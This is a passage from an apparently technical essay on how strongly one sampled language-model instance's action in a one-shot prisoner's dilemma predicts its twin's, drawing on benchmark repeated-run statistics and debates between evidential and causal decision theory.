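The formulas also assume that a reasoner would have seen the action whichever way it turned out. Suppose a developer runs a prompt K times and reports a cooperation if there was at least one. With a uniform prior over θ, the credence that a further run cooperates should then be

$$\frac{K+3}{2(K+2)}$$

If a report says only that at least one run cooperated, the credence that the twin will cooperate is 2/3 for one run, 57% for five and 50.5% for a hundred. The last figure is barely above the prior mean because almost any model would cooperate at least once in a hundred runs. A report that all five runs defected would still be strong evidence, lowering the credence to 1/7. Messing cites evidence that developers have reported the best of several attempts on a public leaderboard.

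Selection can also happen while an instance is running. Suppose a monitor stops most runs that start planning to defect. An instance that reaches its final decision has already passed the monitor, so its cooperation is weak evidence about how often unmonitored runs cooperate. If the monitor also applies to its twin, the usual formulas work with θ replaced by the share of passing runs that cooperate.

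Selecting pairs can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose a pipeline asks two instances the same question and continues only if they agree. Every pair that continues matches, so Δ among those pairs is 1, even if a reasoner knows that θ is one half and the sampler draws the runs independently.

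## How wide should the prior be for a real language model?

A reasoner can estimate how wide their prior should be from two or more runs on each of many prompts, but not from one run on one prompt. If repeated runs on the same prompt agree more often than the overall rate predicts, the prompts must have different action rates, and the size of the excess gives the spread v. Most published data of this kind come from benchmarks, where each run succeeds or fails and θ is the chance that a run on a given task succeeds.

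### Estimating Δ from repeated runs

Suppose a model attempts each of many tasks twice, 60% of all runs succeed, and both runs succeed on 48% of the tasks. For a reasoner facing a randomly chosen task from this set, m is 0.60 and the average of θ² is 0.48. The probability that one run succeeds is 0.48/0.60 = 0.80 if the other succeeded and (0.60 − 0.48)/0.40 = 0.30 if the other failed, so the difference, Δ, is 0.50.

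With the same 60% success rate, both runs would succeed on 36% of tasks if every task were equally hard for the model, so Δ would be 0. If the model always solved the same tasks, both runs would succeed on 60% of all tasks, and Δ would be 1.

People who test AI agents often publish a statistic called pass^k, the probability that k runs on the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.) Since pass^1 is m and pass^2 is the average of θ²,

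$$\Delta=\frac{\text{pass}^2-(\text{pass}^1)^2}{\text{pass}^1\,(1-\text{pass}^1)}$$

where the small 2 in pass² counts runs and the 2 outside the bracket is a square. *WRIT* (2026), which credits the statistic to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues, estimates it by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. The estimate for a task is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, or C(c, k)/C(n, k).

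Squaring the observed success rate c/n overestimates pass^2 on average, because it pairs each run with itself as well as with the others. For example, if a model has a probability of ½ of succeeding on each task, Δ is 0. With two runs per task, c/n is 1 on a quarter of tasks and ½ on half of them, so its square averages 0.375 instead of the correct 0.25. The estimate of Δ would then be 0.5.

Three runs per task are also enough to estimate Δ. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports pass@3, pass@1 and pass^3. The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is the share of tasks whose three runs have mixed results. A task has mixed results with probability 3θ(1 − θ), so averaging over tasks gives a gap of 3m(1 − m)(1 − Δ). Many models' scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. A hypothetical model with a drop in that range, scoring 50% on pass@3, 35% on pass@1 and 20%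 on pass^3, would have a Δ of 0.56.

### What benchmarks show

For a reasoner facing a random task, Δ is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than noise within a task. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose that developers publish it alongside accuracy. They ran models 64 times per question on GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools, and on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents.

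In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. They don't report the intraclass correlation, but we can calculate it from their standard errors. Multiplying a model's squared standard error by 507 gives the variance of its observed success rates across tasks. Subtracting the variance that comes from having only 20 runs per task leaves v.

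| Source | Tasks | Model | Single runs that succeed | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA, easiest level (53) | GPT-5 | 62% | 0.77 |
| | GAIA, hardest level (26) | GPT-5 | 44% | 0.63 |
| | GAIA, hardest level (26) | GPT-4o | 7% | 0.30 |
| | FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 | 77% | 0.50 |
| | FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o with search | 64% | 0.74 |
| Li and colleagues | Office tasks (507) | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 0.85 |
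| | | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 0.82 |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 65% | 0.57 |
| | | Kimi-K3 | 57% | 0.47 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 succeed about equally often, but one run is much stronger evidence about the next for Claude Opus 5. After one success on an unknown task, the next run succeeds with probability 94% for Claude Opus 5 and 85% for GPT-5.4. After one failure, that probability is 12% for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for GPT-5.4.

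The estimates have some error. Mustahsan and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o on the easiest level of GAIA fell from 0.65 with two runs per question to 0.56 with 64. Most of that fall comes from pairing runs with themselves, which their formula doesn't correct for. If the true Δ were 0.56, the formula would give about 0.64 at two runs, but the effect is negligible at 64. Some of their within-question noise also comes from timeouts and changing search results rather than the sampler.

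*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) allows only a lower bound on Δ. Agents passed 19.3% of single runs and passed all five runs of a task in 13.8% of cases. After one pass, the chance that the other four runs also pass is 0.138/0.193, or 71%. The chance that a given second run passes is at least that high, so Δ is at least 0.65.

#### The shape of the spread

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits the success rates of individual questions well, where p is the overall accuracy. Its strength is p + (1 − p) = 1, so Δ is one half at any accuracy. Under this distribution, when p = 0.6, two runs both succeed 48% of the time, as in the example above. Wang pooled models of similar accuracy before fitting, which averages away some differences between questions, so Δ for a single model is probably somewhat higher.

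The strength also tends to fall as models get better, because they have success rates near 0 or 1 on more questions. By contrast, a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions has the same success rate on all of them, so Δ is 0. Temperature matters too. When Wang compared pairs of models on questions about short programs, sampling noise contributed more variance than differences between questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2.

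Li and colleagues report how often all 20 runs of a task succeed, which allows a harder test of the beta shape. If every task had the same success rate, Claude Opus 5 would succeed in all 20 runs on 0.03% of tasks. A beta distribution with the mean and Δ from the table predicts 52%, and the actual figure is 47.5%. For Kimi-K3 it predicts 16%, and the actual figure is 17.6%. A beta prior is therefore a reasonable approximation for this kind of task, even over long records.

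### Action rates in social dilemmas

A benchmark task usually has a right answer, while a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has none that everyone accepts. Rates of cooperation could therefore spread differently from rates of success. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran eight model versions 100 times each on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and counted these cooperations:

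| Developer | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | with extended thinking: 96 |

Seven of the eight rates lie within five points of 0 or 100. For a reasoner who knows only that an instance has one of these eight rates, m is 0.51 and Δ is 0.84. Seeing one cooperation would raise their credence that a twin cooperates to 92%, and seeing one defection would lower it to 8%. For someone who starts from a uniform prior, knows that the model is o1, and has seen its 100 runs, Δ is 1/103.

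Explicit reasoning can also move a rate into the middle of the range. In a one-shot game about contributing to a common pool, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 runs when it answered in one step. When Li and Shirado had it work through 15 reasoning steps first, it cooperated in 33% of runs.

These models are older, and the newest evidence from one-shot games comes from prompts with a different instruction. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in several dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running case. They repeated each match-up three times. The five more recent models consistently defected, most often 100% of the time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, compared with 95% on Li and Shirado's prompt.

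The average payoff in that prisoner's dilemma was 1.097 points. Each cooperation takes one point from the player and gives the other player two, so the average payoff exceeds 1 by the cooperation rate, and the models cooperated about 10% of the time. If GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, the other five must have averaged roughly 2%. Δ is then about 0.3 for a reasoner who doesn't know which of the six models is playing. That is much lower than the 0.84 for Li and Shirado's models, mainly because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, did so inconsistently.

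As in Kundu and colleagues' tests, the models submitted a probability for each action, so these are not quite action rates.

#### Differences between providers

Models from different companies can differ widely in how often they cooperate in repeated games, although the earlier rounds make these games imperfect evidence about one-shot play. In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation rates for 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The four larger Anthropic models lay between 69% and 71.5%. In the last of ten rounds, when a move could no longer be rewarded or punished, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. The larger models played only one game against each fixed opponent strategy, so their individual figures are imprecise.

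The 71.5% pools rounds with different prompts, so it is not the θ of any single prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. The model was fairly predictable in each kind of round, even though the pooled rate is middling.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports pooled rates in the middle. When partners were shuffled between rounds, which is closer to one-shot play than keeping a fixed partner, Phi cooperated in 50% of its decisions, Qwen in all of them, and humans in 28.5%. As with Gemma 4 in Foster's game, Phi's 50% could combine prompts on which it always cooperates with prompts on which it never does.

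### Ten defections in ten runs

A model that defects on all ten runs of a prompt may still cooperate occasionally. If it cooperates on 5% of runs, it has a 60% chance of defecting ten times in a row. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the category "never solved" for tasks that fail on every repeated run, but saying in the same way that this model never cooperates would overstate what ten runs show.

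Starting from a uniform prior, the developer's credence that the next instance cooperates is 1/12, and Δ is 1/13. They should still have 5% credence that θ is above 24%. Other priors give these results:

| Prior before the ten runs | Credence that the next instance cooperates | The same, after one more cooperation | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.3% | 15.4% | 0.077 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.5% | 12.5% | 0.083 |
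| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 1.0% | 9.8% | 0.089 |

Beta(0.1, 0.1) roughly matches the spread among Li and Shirado's eight models. The three values of Δ are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.83 before any runs and close together after ten, but the credences in cooperation still differ by a factor of eight. Ten runs are therefore enough for a developer who only wants to know how much the next action will matter, but not for one who wants to know whether the true cooperation rate is nearer 1% or 8%.

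A record of three runs leaves much more uncertainty than a record of 100. After three defections, the uniform prior gives a 20% credence in cooperation and a Δ of 1/6. DeepSeek R1's record of no cooperations in 100 runs lowers these to about 1% and 1/103.

### Could an instance forecast its own rate?

An instance usually has no such log, but it might be able to predict how its model behaves. An accurate forecast would narrow its prior just as a log does. If its prior for θ then had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of two percentage points, v would be 0.0004 and Δ would be 0.0016.

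If forecasts have correlation ρ with measured rates, the best linear use of a forecast removes a fraction ρ² of the variance v. Blandfort and Pawar found correlations of 0.24 when models saw the exact test questions and 0.19 when they saw their own records, which would reduce v by only about 6% and 4%.

By comparison, observing one run removes a fraction Δ of the spread on average. If Δ is 0.5, a forecast would need a correlation of 0.71 to be as useful as observing one run. Unless models predict their own behavior much better in a prisoner's dilemma than in those experiments, an instance's forecast of what its model tends to do should barely narrow its prior.

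An instance that sees why defecting earns more can't conclude from this alone that its θ is near zero. Tewolde and colleagues saw cases where GPT-4o recognized that one action was better for it whatever the others did, but still submitted a mixed strategy to "stay unpredictable".

A model's general knowledge of AI behaviour can also be out of date. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Flash models. A new model that based its prior on published results for its predecessors could be badly wrong about m, so it should keep that prior weak.

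### Which tasks should the spread cover?

The benchmark figures suit a reasoner who faces a random task from the benchmark and can't tell how it differs from the rest. An instance can read its task, so it can usually tell something. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that Li and colleagues also tested, shows how much this changes:

| What the reasoner knows about the task | Single runs that succeed | Δ | Second success, after one success |
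|---|---|---|---|
| It is one of the 507 | 32% | 0.73 | 82% |
| It is a retail task | 69% | 0.63 | 88% |
| It is an auto insurance task | 8% | 0.48 | 53% |

An instance that has just succeeded on an insurance task would estimate an 82% chance that its twin also succeeds if it used the figures for the whole benchmark, but the figures for insurance tasks support only 53%. Part of the spread across the benchmark came from differences between business areas, and the instance already knows which area it is working in.

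The same mistake is possible in social dilemmas. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in five situations: the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the round after each of the four possible outcomes. They asked 50 times per situation, with settings that make outputs relatively deterministic. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated every time in four of the situations and never in the fifth, when its opponent had just exploited it. For someone who knows the model but not which situation it faces, Δ is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 mixed their actions more, so Δ is lower for them, at about 0.66 and 0.49.

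No instance is in that position, because its prompt includes what happened in the previous round. For an instance of Claude Sonnet 4 in the first round, the relevant record is 50 cooperations in 50 runs, and updating a uniform prior on it gives a Δ of 1/53. This assumes the rest of the prompt is the same as in those runs. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always.

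Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, such as all tasks, all insurance tasks and all runs on one exact prompt, and the frequencies in these classes differ. An instance should use everything it knows about its own case, which favours the narrowest class. But that class, runs of this model on this exact prompt, usually has no published record, so the instance must judge which other prompts and models are similar enough to inform its prior.

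The published class closest to the running case is recent models told to maximize their own points, which cooperated about 2% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' games. This supports a low prior mean but gives little information about the prior's strength. If every recent model cooperates on about one run in fifty, one cooperation should barely raise the credence that a twin cooperates, but if a few models and prompts produce nearly all the cooperation, it should raise that credence to about one half. A researcher could test which is closer to the truth by rerunning a recent model on the prompts where it cooperated once.

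## Does a chosen action count as a sample, and when does that change the decision?

The estimates so far are meant for an observer who sees one instance act and then predicts what its twin will do. An instance that is still deciding is in a different position, because it has not yet chosen the action that the prediction would be based on.

An observer should treat an instance's chosen action as a sample like any other, because the sampler draws both the instance's deliberation and its answer from the distribution that the twins share. The probability of cooperating, θ, is the total probability of all the chains of reasoning that end in cooperation, including those that consider what the twin will do. If a developer had instead typed "cooperate" into the instance's reply, the word would not be evidence about the twin, because the developer would have typed it whatever θ was.

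It is more controversial whether the instance itself should treat its chosen action as a sample, and whether doing so gives it a reason to cooperate. Eells (1985) explains in *Causal Decision Theory* that an agent deliberating under EDT works out how each act would change its beliefs. Under EDT, the instance should therefore update on each action it considers, as an observer would. CDT in effect evaluates each action as if someone had typed it in instead of the model sampling it.

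### How large must Δ be?

Let p be the credence that the twin cooperates if this instance does, and q the credence that the twin cooperates if this instance defects. Under EDT, an instance in the running case expects 2p points from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting. Cooperating is better if 2p − 2q is more than 1, which means

$$\Delta>\frac{1}{2}$$

For a beta prior, this requires a + b to be below 1. Four priors with a mean of one half give these results:

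| Prior | Δ | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.05, 0.05) | 0.91 | 1.91 | 1.09 | Cooperating |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Either |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 | Defecting |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.91 | Defecting |

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the prior mean doesn't affect the threshold, because cooperating always lowers an instance's own payoff by one point and raises its twin's by two. The prior mean does matter in some other prisoner's dilemmas. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains two points against a cooperator but only one against a defector. The threshold is then (1 + m)/(3 + m), which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as m, the prior mean probability of cooperation, rises from 0 to 1.

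These thresholds assume that an instance wants points only for itself. One that valued its twin's points as highly as its own would cooperate under either theory, since it would give up one point to give its twin two.

Larger stakes change the answer much more than the choice of a default prior does. Suppose an instance gets $1,001,000 for defecting against a cooperator, $1,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,000 if both defect, and nothing for cooperating against a defector. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000p and defecting is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000q, so EDT recommends cooperating if Δ is above 0.001. With a beta prior, that requires a + b to be below 999. An instance that started from a uniform prior could see up to 996 runs and still have reason to cooperate.

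These amounts come from Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have used to compare the two theories since 1969. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing, depending on what a predictor expected the agent to do. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that it contains the million. In the twin version, the agent gets the million if the twin cooperates, and an extra thousand if the agent itself defects.

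#### Many twins

With N twins, an instance should expect NΔ more cooperators if it cooperates than if it defects. Suppose each instance can pay one point to give two points to every other instance. EDT then recommends paying if 2NΔ is more than 1, so the threshold for Δ falls to 1/(2N). With 30 twins the threshold is 1/60, and the Δ from a uniform prior is well above that. An instance that started from a uniform prior and then saw 5,000 runs would have a Δ of 1/5,003, so EDT would recommend paying only if it had at least 2,502 twins.

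A larger group lowers the threshold only if every twin receives the full benefit. If an instance plays a separate prisoner's dilemma against each of 30 twins, and its one action applies in every game, it gives up 30 points by cooperating instead of one, and the threshold stays at 1/2. If the instance and its 30 twins contribute to a common pool that doubles the contributions and divides the total equally, the threshold is 0.48.

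### Why causal decision theory still recommends defecting

A defender of CDT can accept all these values of Δ. When two players know that they think alike, cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Cooperating is good evidence that the other player cooperates but doesn't cause the other to do so. Under CDT, an instance uses the same credence about its twin whichever action it is evaluating. With a uniform prior, that credence is one half, so cooperating is worth one point and defecting two.

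One argument for CDT is based on what a well-informed adviser would say. A developer who knew θ and wanted an instance to earn as many points as possible would tell it to defect, whatever θ was. The instance can work out this advice without hearing it, so doing the opposite seems perverse. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) answers that a Newcomb problem exists only if the chooser lacks information about the relevant causal factors, whether or not anyone else has it. The instance learns nothing about θ from advice that would be the same for every θ, so its own action is still evidence.

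The same records can also lead to different conclusions under the two theories. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), EDT needs no causal model, because one can estimate its expected values by observing how similar agents chose and how they fared. Suppose the eight model versions that Li and Shirado tested played against twins for the points in the running case, each cooperating at its recorded rate. Instances that cooperated would average 1.85 points, and those that defected would average 1.16. But within any one model, instances that defected would average exactly one point more than those that cooperated. An instance of o1, which cooperated 16% of the time, would average 0.32 points if it cooperated and 1.32 if it defected. Cooperators would do better overall because most of them are instances of models that nearly always cooperate.

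An instance that didn't know which of the eight models it was would use the first comparison under EDT. A defender of CDT would reply that cooperating can't turn an instance of o1 into an instance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the instance knew that it was o1 and had seen the record of 100 runs, the disagreement would make no practical difference, because Δ would be 1/103. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that EDT fails when a worse choice is correlated with a better outcome in the class of agents an agent thinks it belongs to. An instance that put itself in too broad a class would make this mistake.

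The case for CDT is somewhat stronger with sampled twins than with deterministic copies. Defecting is attractive because it earns three points against a cooperator, but two copies that always act alike never reach that outcome. Sampled twins sometimes act differently, and when θ is one half they do so half the time.

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an instance should choose as if it were deciding the output of the decision procedure it shares with its twin.

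### Do an instance's motives screen off its action?

Eells tried to show that EDT, properly applied, gives the same advice as CDT. In the usual example, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. But someone who has noticed the desire, or "tickle", already has this evidence whether or not they smoke. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, the desire screens off smoking from the lesion, and EDT then recommends smoking. Eells extended this tickle defence to Newcomb's problem. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires can anticipate its choice, so it learns nothing new by choosing.

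Whether this works for twins depends on how models differ. Suppose a model is equally likely to be of either of two kinds. Runs initially lean towards cooperation 95% of the time in one kind and 5% of the time in the other. In both kinds, the final action matches the initial leaning in a random 95% of runs. θ is then 0.905 for the first kind and 0.095 for the second, and Δ is 0.66, so EDT recommends cooperating. Now suppose an instance learns that it leans towards cooperation. Its credence that the twin cooperates rises to 86%. Its final action doesn't change this credence, because both kinds depart from their leanings equally often. Δ is therefore zero, and EDT recommends defecting.

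Suppose instead that both kinds of model lean each way half the time and differ only in what they do next. Whatever the initial leaning, one kind cooperates on 90.5% of runs and the other on 9.5%. An instance then learns nothing about its model by noticing its leaning, and Δ stays at 0.66. The tickle defence works only to the extent that models differ in motives an instance can notice before it acts.

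*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* gives two exceptions to the defence: agents that lack an effective model of themselves, and agents that think they belong to a class whose members decide in a similar way. Both exceptions seem to apply to instances. Blandfort and Pawar found that instances predict their own tendencies poorly, and twins share the whole procedure that turns motives into actions. Even an instance that knew its desires perfectly wouldn't know from them which action that procedure would produce.

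An instance can't avoid this by waiting until its reasoning is complete. Suppose it has concluded that it should cooperate and only has to answer. If answers depart from the preceding reasoning only through random slips, the answer adds no evidence beyond what the reasoning provided, so EDT seems to recommend answering "defect". But the thought "I was going to cooperate, so now I can safely defect" is a further step of reasoning. The twin may take this step too, at a rate the instance doesn't know, so taking it is evidence that the twin does the same. Only a random slip would carry no such evidence, and an instance can't choose to make one.

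*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* reports another objection, Huttegger's, that neither Eells nor Richard Jeffrey, who argued along similar lines, adequately explained how an agent comes to know its own beliefs and desires fully. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues that even if deliberation did make acts irrelevant as evidence, Eells's procedure wouldn't always settle on the right act. But it accepts his conclusion for problems where the rational action is better whatever the circumstances. For a defender of CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is such an action, so in that case the tickle defence depends entirely on whether screening off happens.

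### Can an instance predict a choice it is still making?

Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent should have any credence about which option it will choose. The formula for Δ seems to require one, because it contains m, the credence that this instance cooperates.

The main arguments involve bets. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), quotes Wolfgang Spohn's observation that an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends on how much it stands to gain, not on the odds. Suppose an instance thinks defecting is worth one point more than cooperating. If it can stake 8 points and get back 10 if it cooperates, it should take the bet and cooperate, because the net gain of 2 outweighs the lost point. If it can stake 0.1 and get back 1, it should refuse, even though the odds are far better, because the net gain of 0.9 is less than the point it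 would lose by cooperating. No single betting rate fits both choices, so if a credence is a betting rate, the instance has no credence about whether it will cooperate.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from the same link between bets and credences. An instance that prefers to defect should pay up to the full prize for a bet that it will defect, because it can make sure it wins, so its betting rate is 1. If that rate were also its credence, the instance would be certain that it will defect, and cooperating would no longer be a serious possibility. A theory of rational choice would then be of no use, since the only available option would be the one it recommends. Levi concludes that an agent should not assign probabilities to its options. His objection is that probabilities unconnected to betting and expected value would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation,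 not that assigning them is incoherent.

Newcomb's problem specifies the probability of each choice given each prediction, but EDT requires the probability of each prediction given each choice. Converting one into the other requires unconditional probabilities for the predictions, which, combined with the specified probabilities, imply probabilities for the agent's own choices. Levi therefore denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem.

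Rabinowicz answers that EDT uses only the probabilities of consequences given actions, and an agent could have those without having any probability for the actions themselves. But he also points out that conditional probabilities in both directions usually determine the unconditional ones. This matters for twins, because exchangeability makes the two directions the same. The credence that the twin cooperates if this instance does equals the credence that this instance cooperates if the twin does. Solving for the prior mean gives

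$$m=\frac{q}{1-p+q}$$

For a uniform prior, p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, so m is 1/2. An instance that accepts Levi's thesis therefore can't treat its own action and its twin's as exchangeable while deliberating.

An instance could still get p and q without forming any opinion about its own choice. If a developer had recorded thousands of pairs of twins from many models, the instance could look up how often the second cooperated when the first did. Levi allows theories that evaluate each option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. With the same p and q, such a theory gives the same threshold for Δ.

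The betting arguments also have a weakness here, because offering an instance a bet on its own action changes the prompt and the payoffs, so its response reveals little about how it would act without the offer. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rebuts many of the main arguments for the thesis and proposes several uses for credences about one's own options. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it.

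Rabinowicz suggests a milder reading, in which people can switch between predicting a choice and making it but can't do both at once. He notes that an agent who predicted its choice yesterday may still remember all the evidence for that prediction today. Under the milder reading, an instance can estimate Δ first and use the result when it decides.

### Agents that update on their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues make this kind of self-prediction part of a formal theory. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" have credences about whole universes. Each universe λ combines a policy for the agent, which gives the probability of its actions, with an environment, which gives the probability of what it observes and can include other agents. After taking action a following history h, the agent updates the weight of each universe:

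$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

Here ρ(a | h) is the agent's overall credence that it would take that action. The update gives more weight to universes that made the action likely. The agent uses the updated weights to predict what it will observe, and chooses the action with the best predicted results. Meulemans and colleagues take this rule from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Under the causal alternative, only observations change the weights.

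A small example in an appendix shows the difference. Two universes are equally likely. In the first, the agent and its environment each independently produce outcome 0 with probability 1 − ε, and in the second with probability ε. If ε is 0.02, these are the action rates of 0.98 and 0.02 from earlier. When the embedded agent considers an action of 0, its credence that the environment will also produce 0 rises from 50% to 96%. A conventional agent, which has credences only about environments, stays at 50%.

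Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between the agent and its environment by the mutual information between policy π and environment ν:

$$I(\pi;\nu)=E\left[\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}\right]$$

This is the average amount that learning the policy would reveal about the environment, or vice versa. It is zero if the agent's credences about the two are independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the embedded agent then acts exactly like a conventional one, because its own actions give it no evidence about its environment.

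Mutual information can't replace Δ, however. For the unlabelled coin, the bias on one toss and the bias on another have one bit of mutual information, because learning one bias would reveal the other. If the possible biases were 69% and 71%, the mutual information would still be one bit, but Δ would fall from 0.19 to less than 0.0005, because a single action barely helps to tell 69% from 71%. Meulemans and colleagues note that a strongly coupled prior can even give exactly the same predictions as an uncoupled one.

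#### What happens after learning

In one of their examples, two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running case, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from a large class of deterministic policies. Let m_k be the prior weight of the policies that would defect in each of the first k rounds if the other player did too. After k rounds of mutual defection,

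$$\Delta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

This is also the agent's credence that the other agent is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues derive a condition for cooperating that is equivalent to Δ > 1/2, the same threshold as before.

Suppose α is 0.2, and policies with 60%, 35% and 20% of the weight would defect in the first round, the first two rounds and the first three rounds, respectively. Δ then rises from 0.20 to 0.29, 0.42 and 0.56. The agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards, because after three rounds of matching moves each thinks the other is probably a copy. If policies that always defect have 30% of the weight, cooperation can start only if α is above 0.23. Δ rises here because the agents are learning that they are alike. Twins know this from the start, and they learn from further samples which action their model favours.

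Meulemans and colleagues also prove a general result for repeated games in which everyone sees every action. If the agents' priors give some weight to the truth and to every possible history, they eventually reach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to a small error. Each agent's policy is then the best one by its own credences, and those credences closely match what happens. If the agents also share credences, their play approaches a stricter equilibrium, in which everyone agrees about what a deviation would mean.

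Neither result guarantees cooperation, since always defecting can also be such an equilibrium. In more general environments, where agents may be unsure of the rewards, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of credences. For example, an agent that believed any change in its behaviour would be disastrous would never make one, and so would never find out that it was wrong.

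### What if an instance becomes sure that its model cooperates?

The evidential case for cooperating seems to undermine itself. Suppose Δ is above 1/2, and an instance works out that every instance reasoning as it does will cooperate. The instance is then nearly certain that θ is close to 1. But its action was evidence about the twin only because it was uncertain about θ. Without that uncertainty, it would apparently do better to defect, and so would its twin.

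This argument moves too quickly, because being nearly sure of cooperation doesn't by itself make Δ small. Both v and m(1 − m) shrink as m approaches 1, and their ratio, Δ, depends on what the remaining doubt is about. Suppose an instance thinks its model almost certainly cooperates apart from occasional slips, but may instead defect apart from equally occasional slips:

| Credence that the model is a defector | Slip rate | Credence that an instance cooperates | Twin cooperates, if this instance defects | Δ |
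|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 90% | 0.09 |

The instance is equally confident of cooperation in both rows. In the first, its own defection would probably mean that it was wrong about its model, so the twin would probably defect too, and EDT recommends cooperating. In the second, a defection would probably be a slip that the twin is unlikely to share, so EDT recommends defecting. When the doubt about the model and the slip rate are both small, Δ is roughly the doubt divided by the sum of the two. In the running case, EDT therefore recommends cooperating only if the doubt is larger than the slip rate.

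So the objection defeats the case for cooperating if the instance's confidence comes from a long log of runs on the same prompt, but not if it comes only from an argument that models like it will cooperate. Such an argument could be wrong, or the model might not follow it, and that doubt applies to both twins. The log removes this doubt and leaves only the slips.

Confidence in defection works the same way, because the threshold doesn't depend on m. An instance that is 98.9% sure its model defects, with the doubt split as in the first row, expects 1.82 points from cooperating and about 1 from defecting. So if instances with that kind of doubt conclude that everyone defects, they have a reason to cooperate, which would make the conclusion false.

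*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that EDT can't evaluate an action that an agent is certain it won't take, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by treating certainty as a limit. They give mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, and let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, defecting implies that the twin defects, so cooperating is best. But if ε went to cases in which only one player defects, the limit would still be certain cooperation, and defecting would be best. Certainty about what both players will do therefore doesn't determine what a deviation would imply about the twin.

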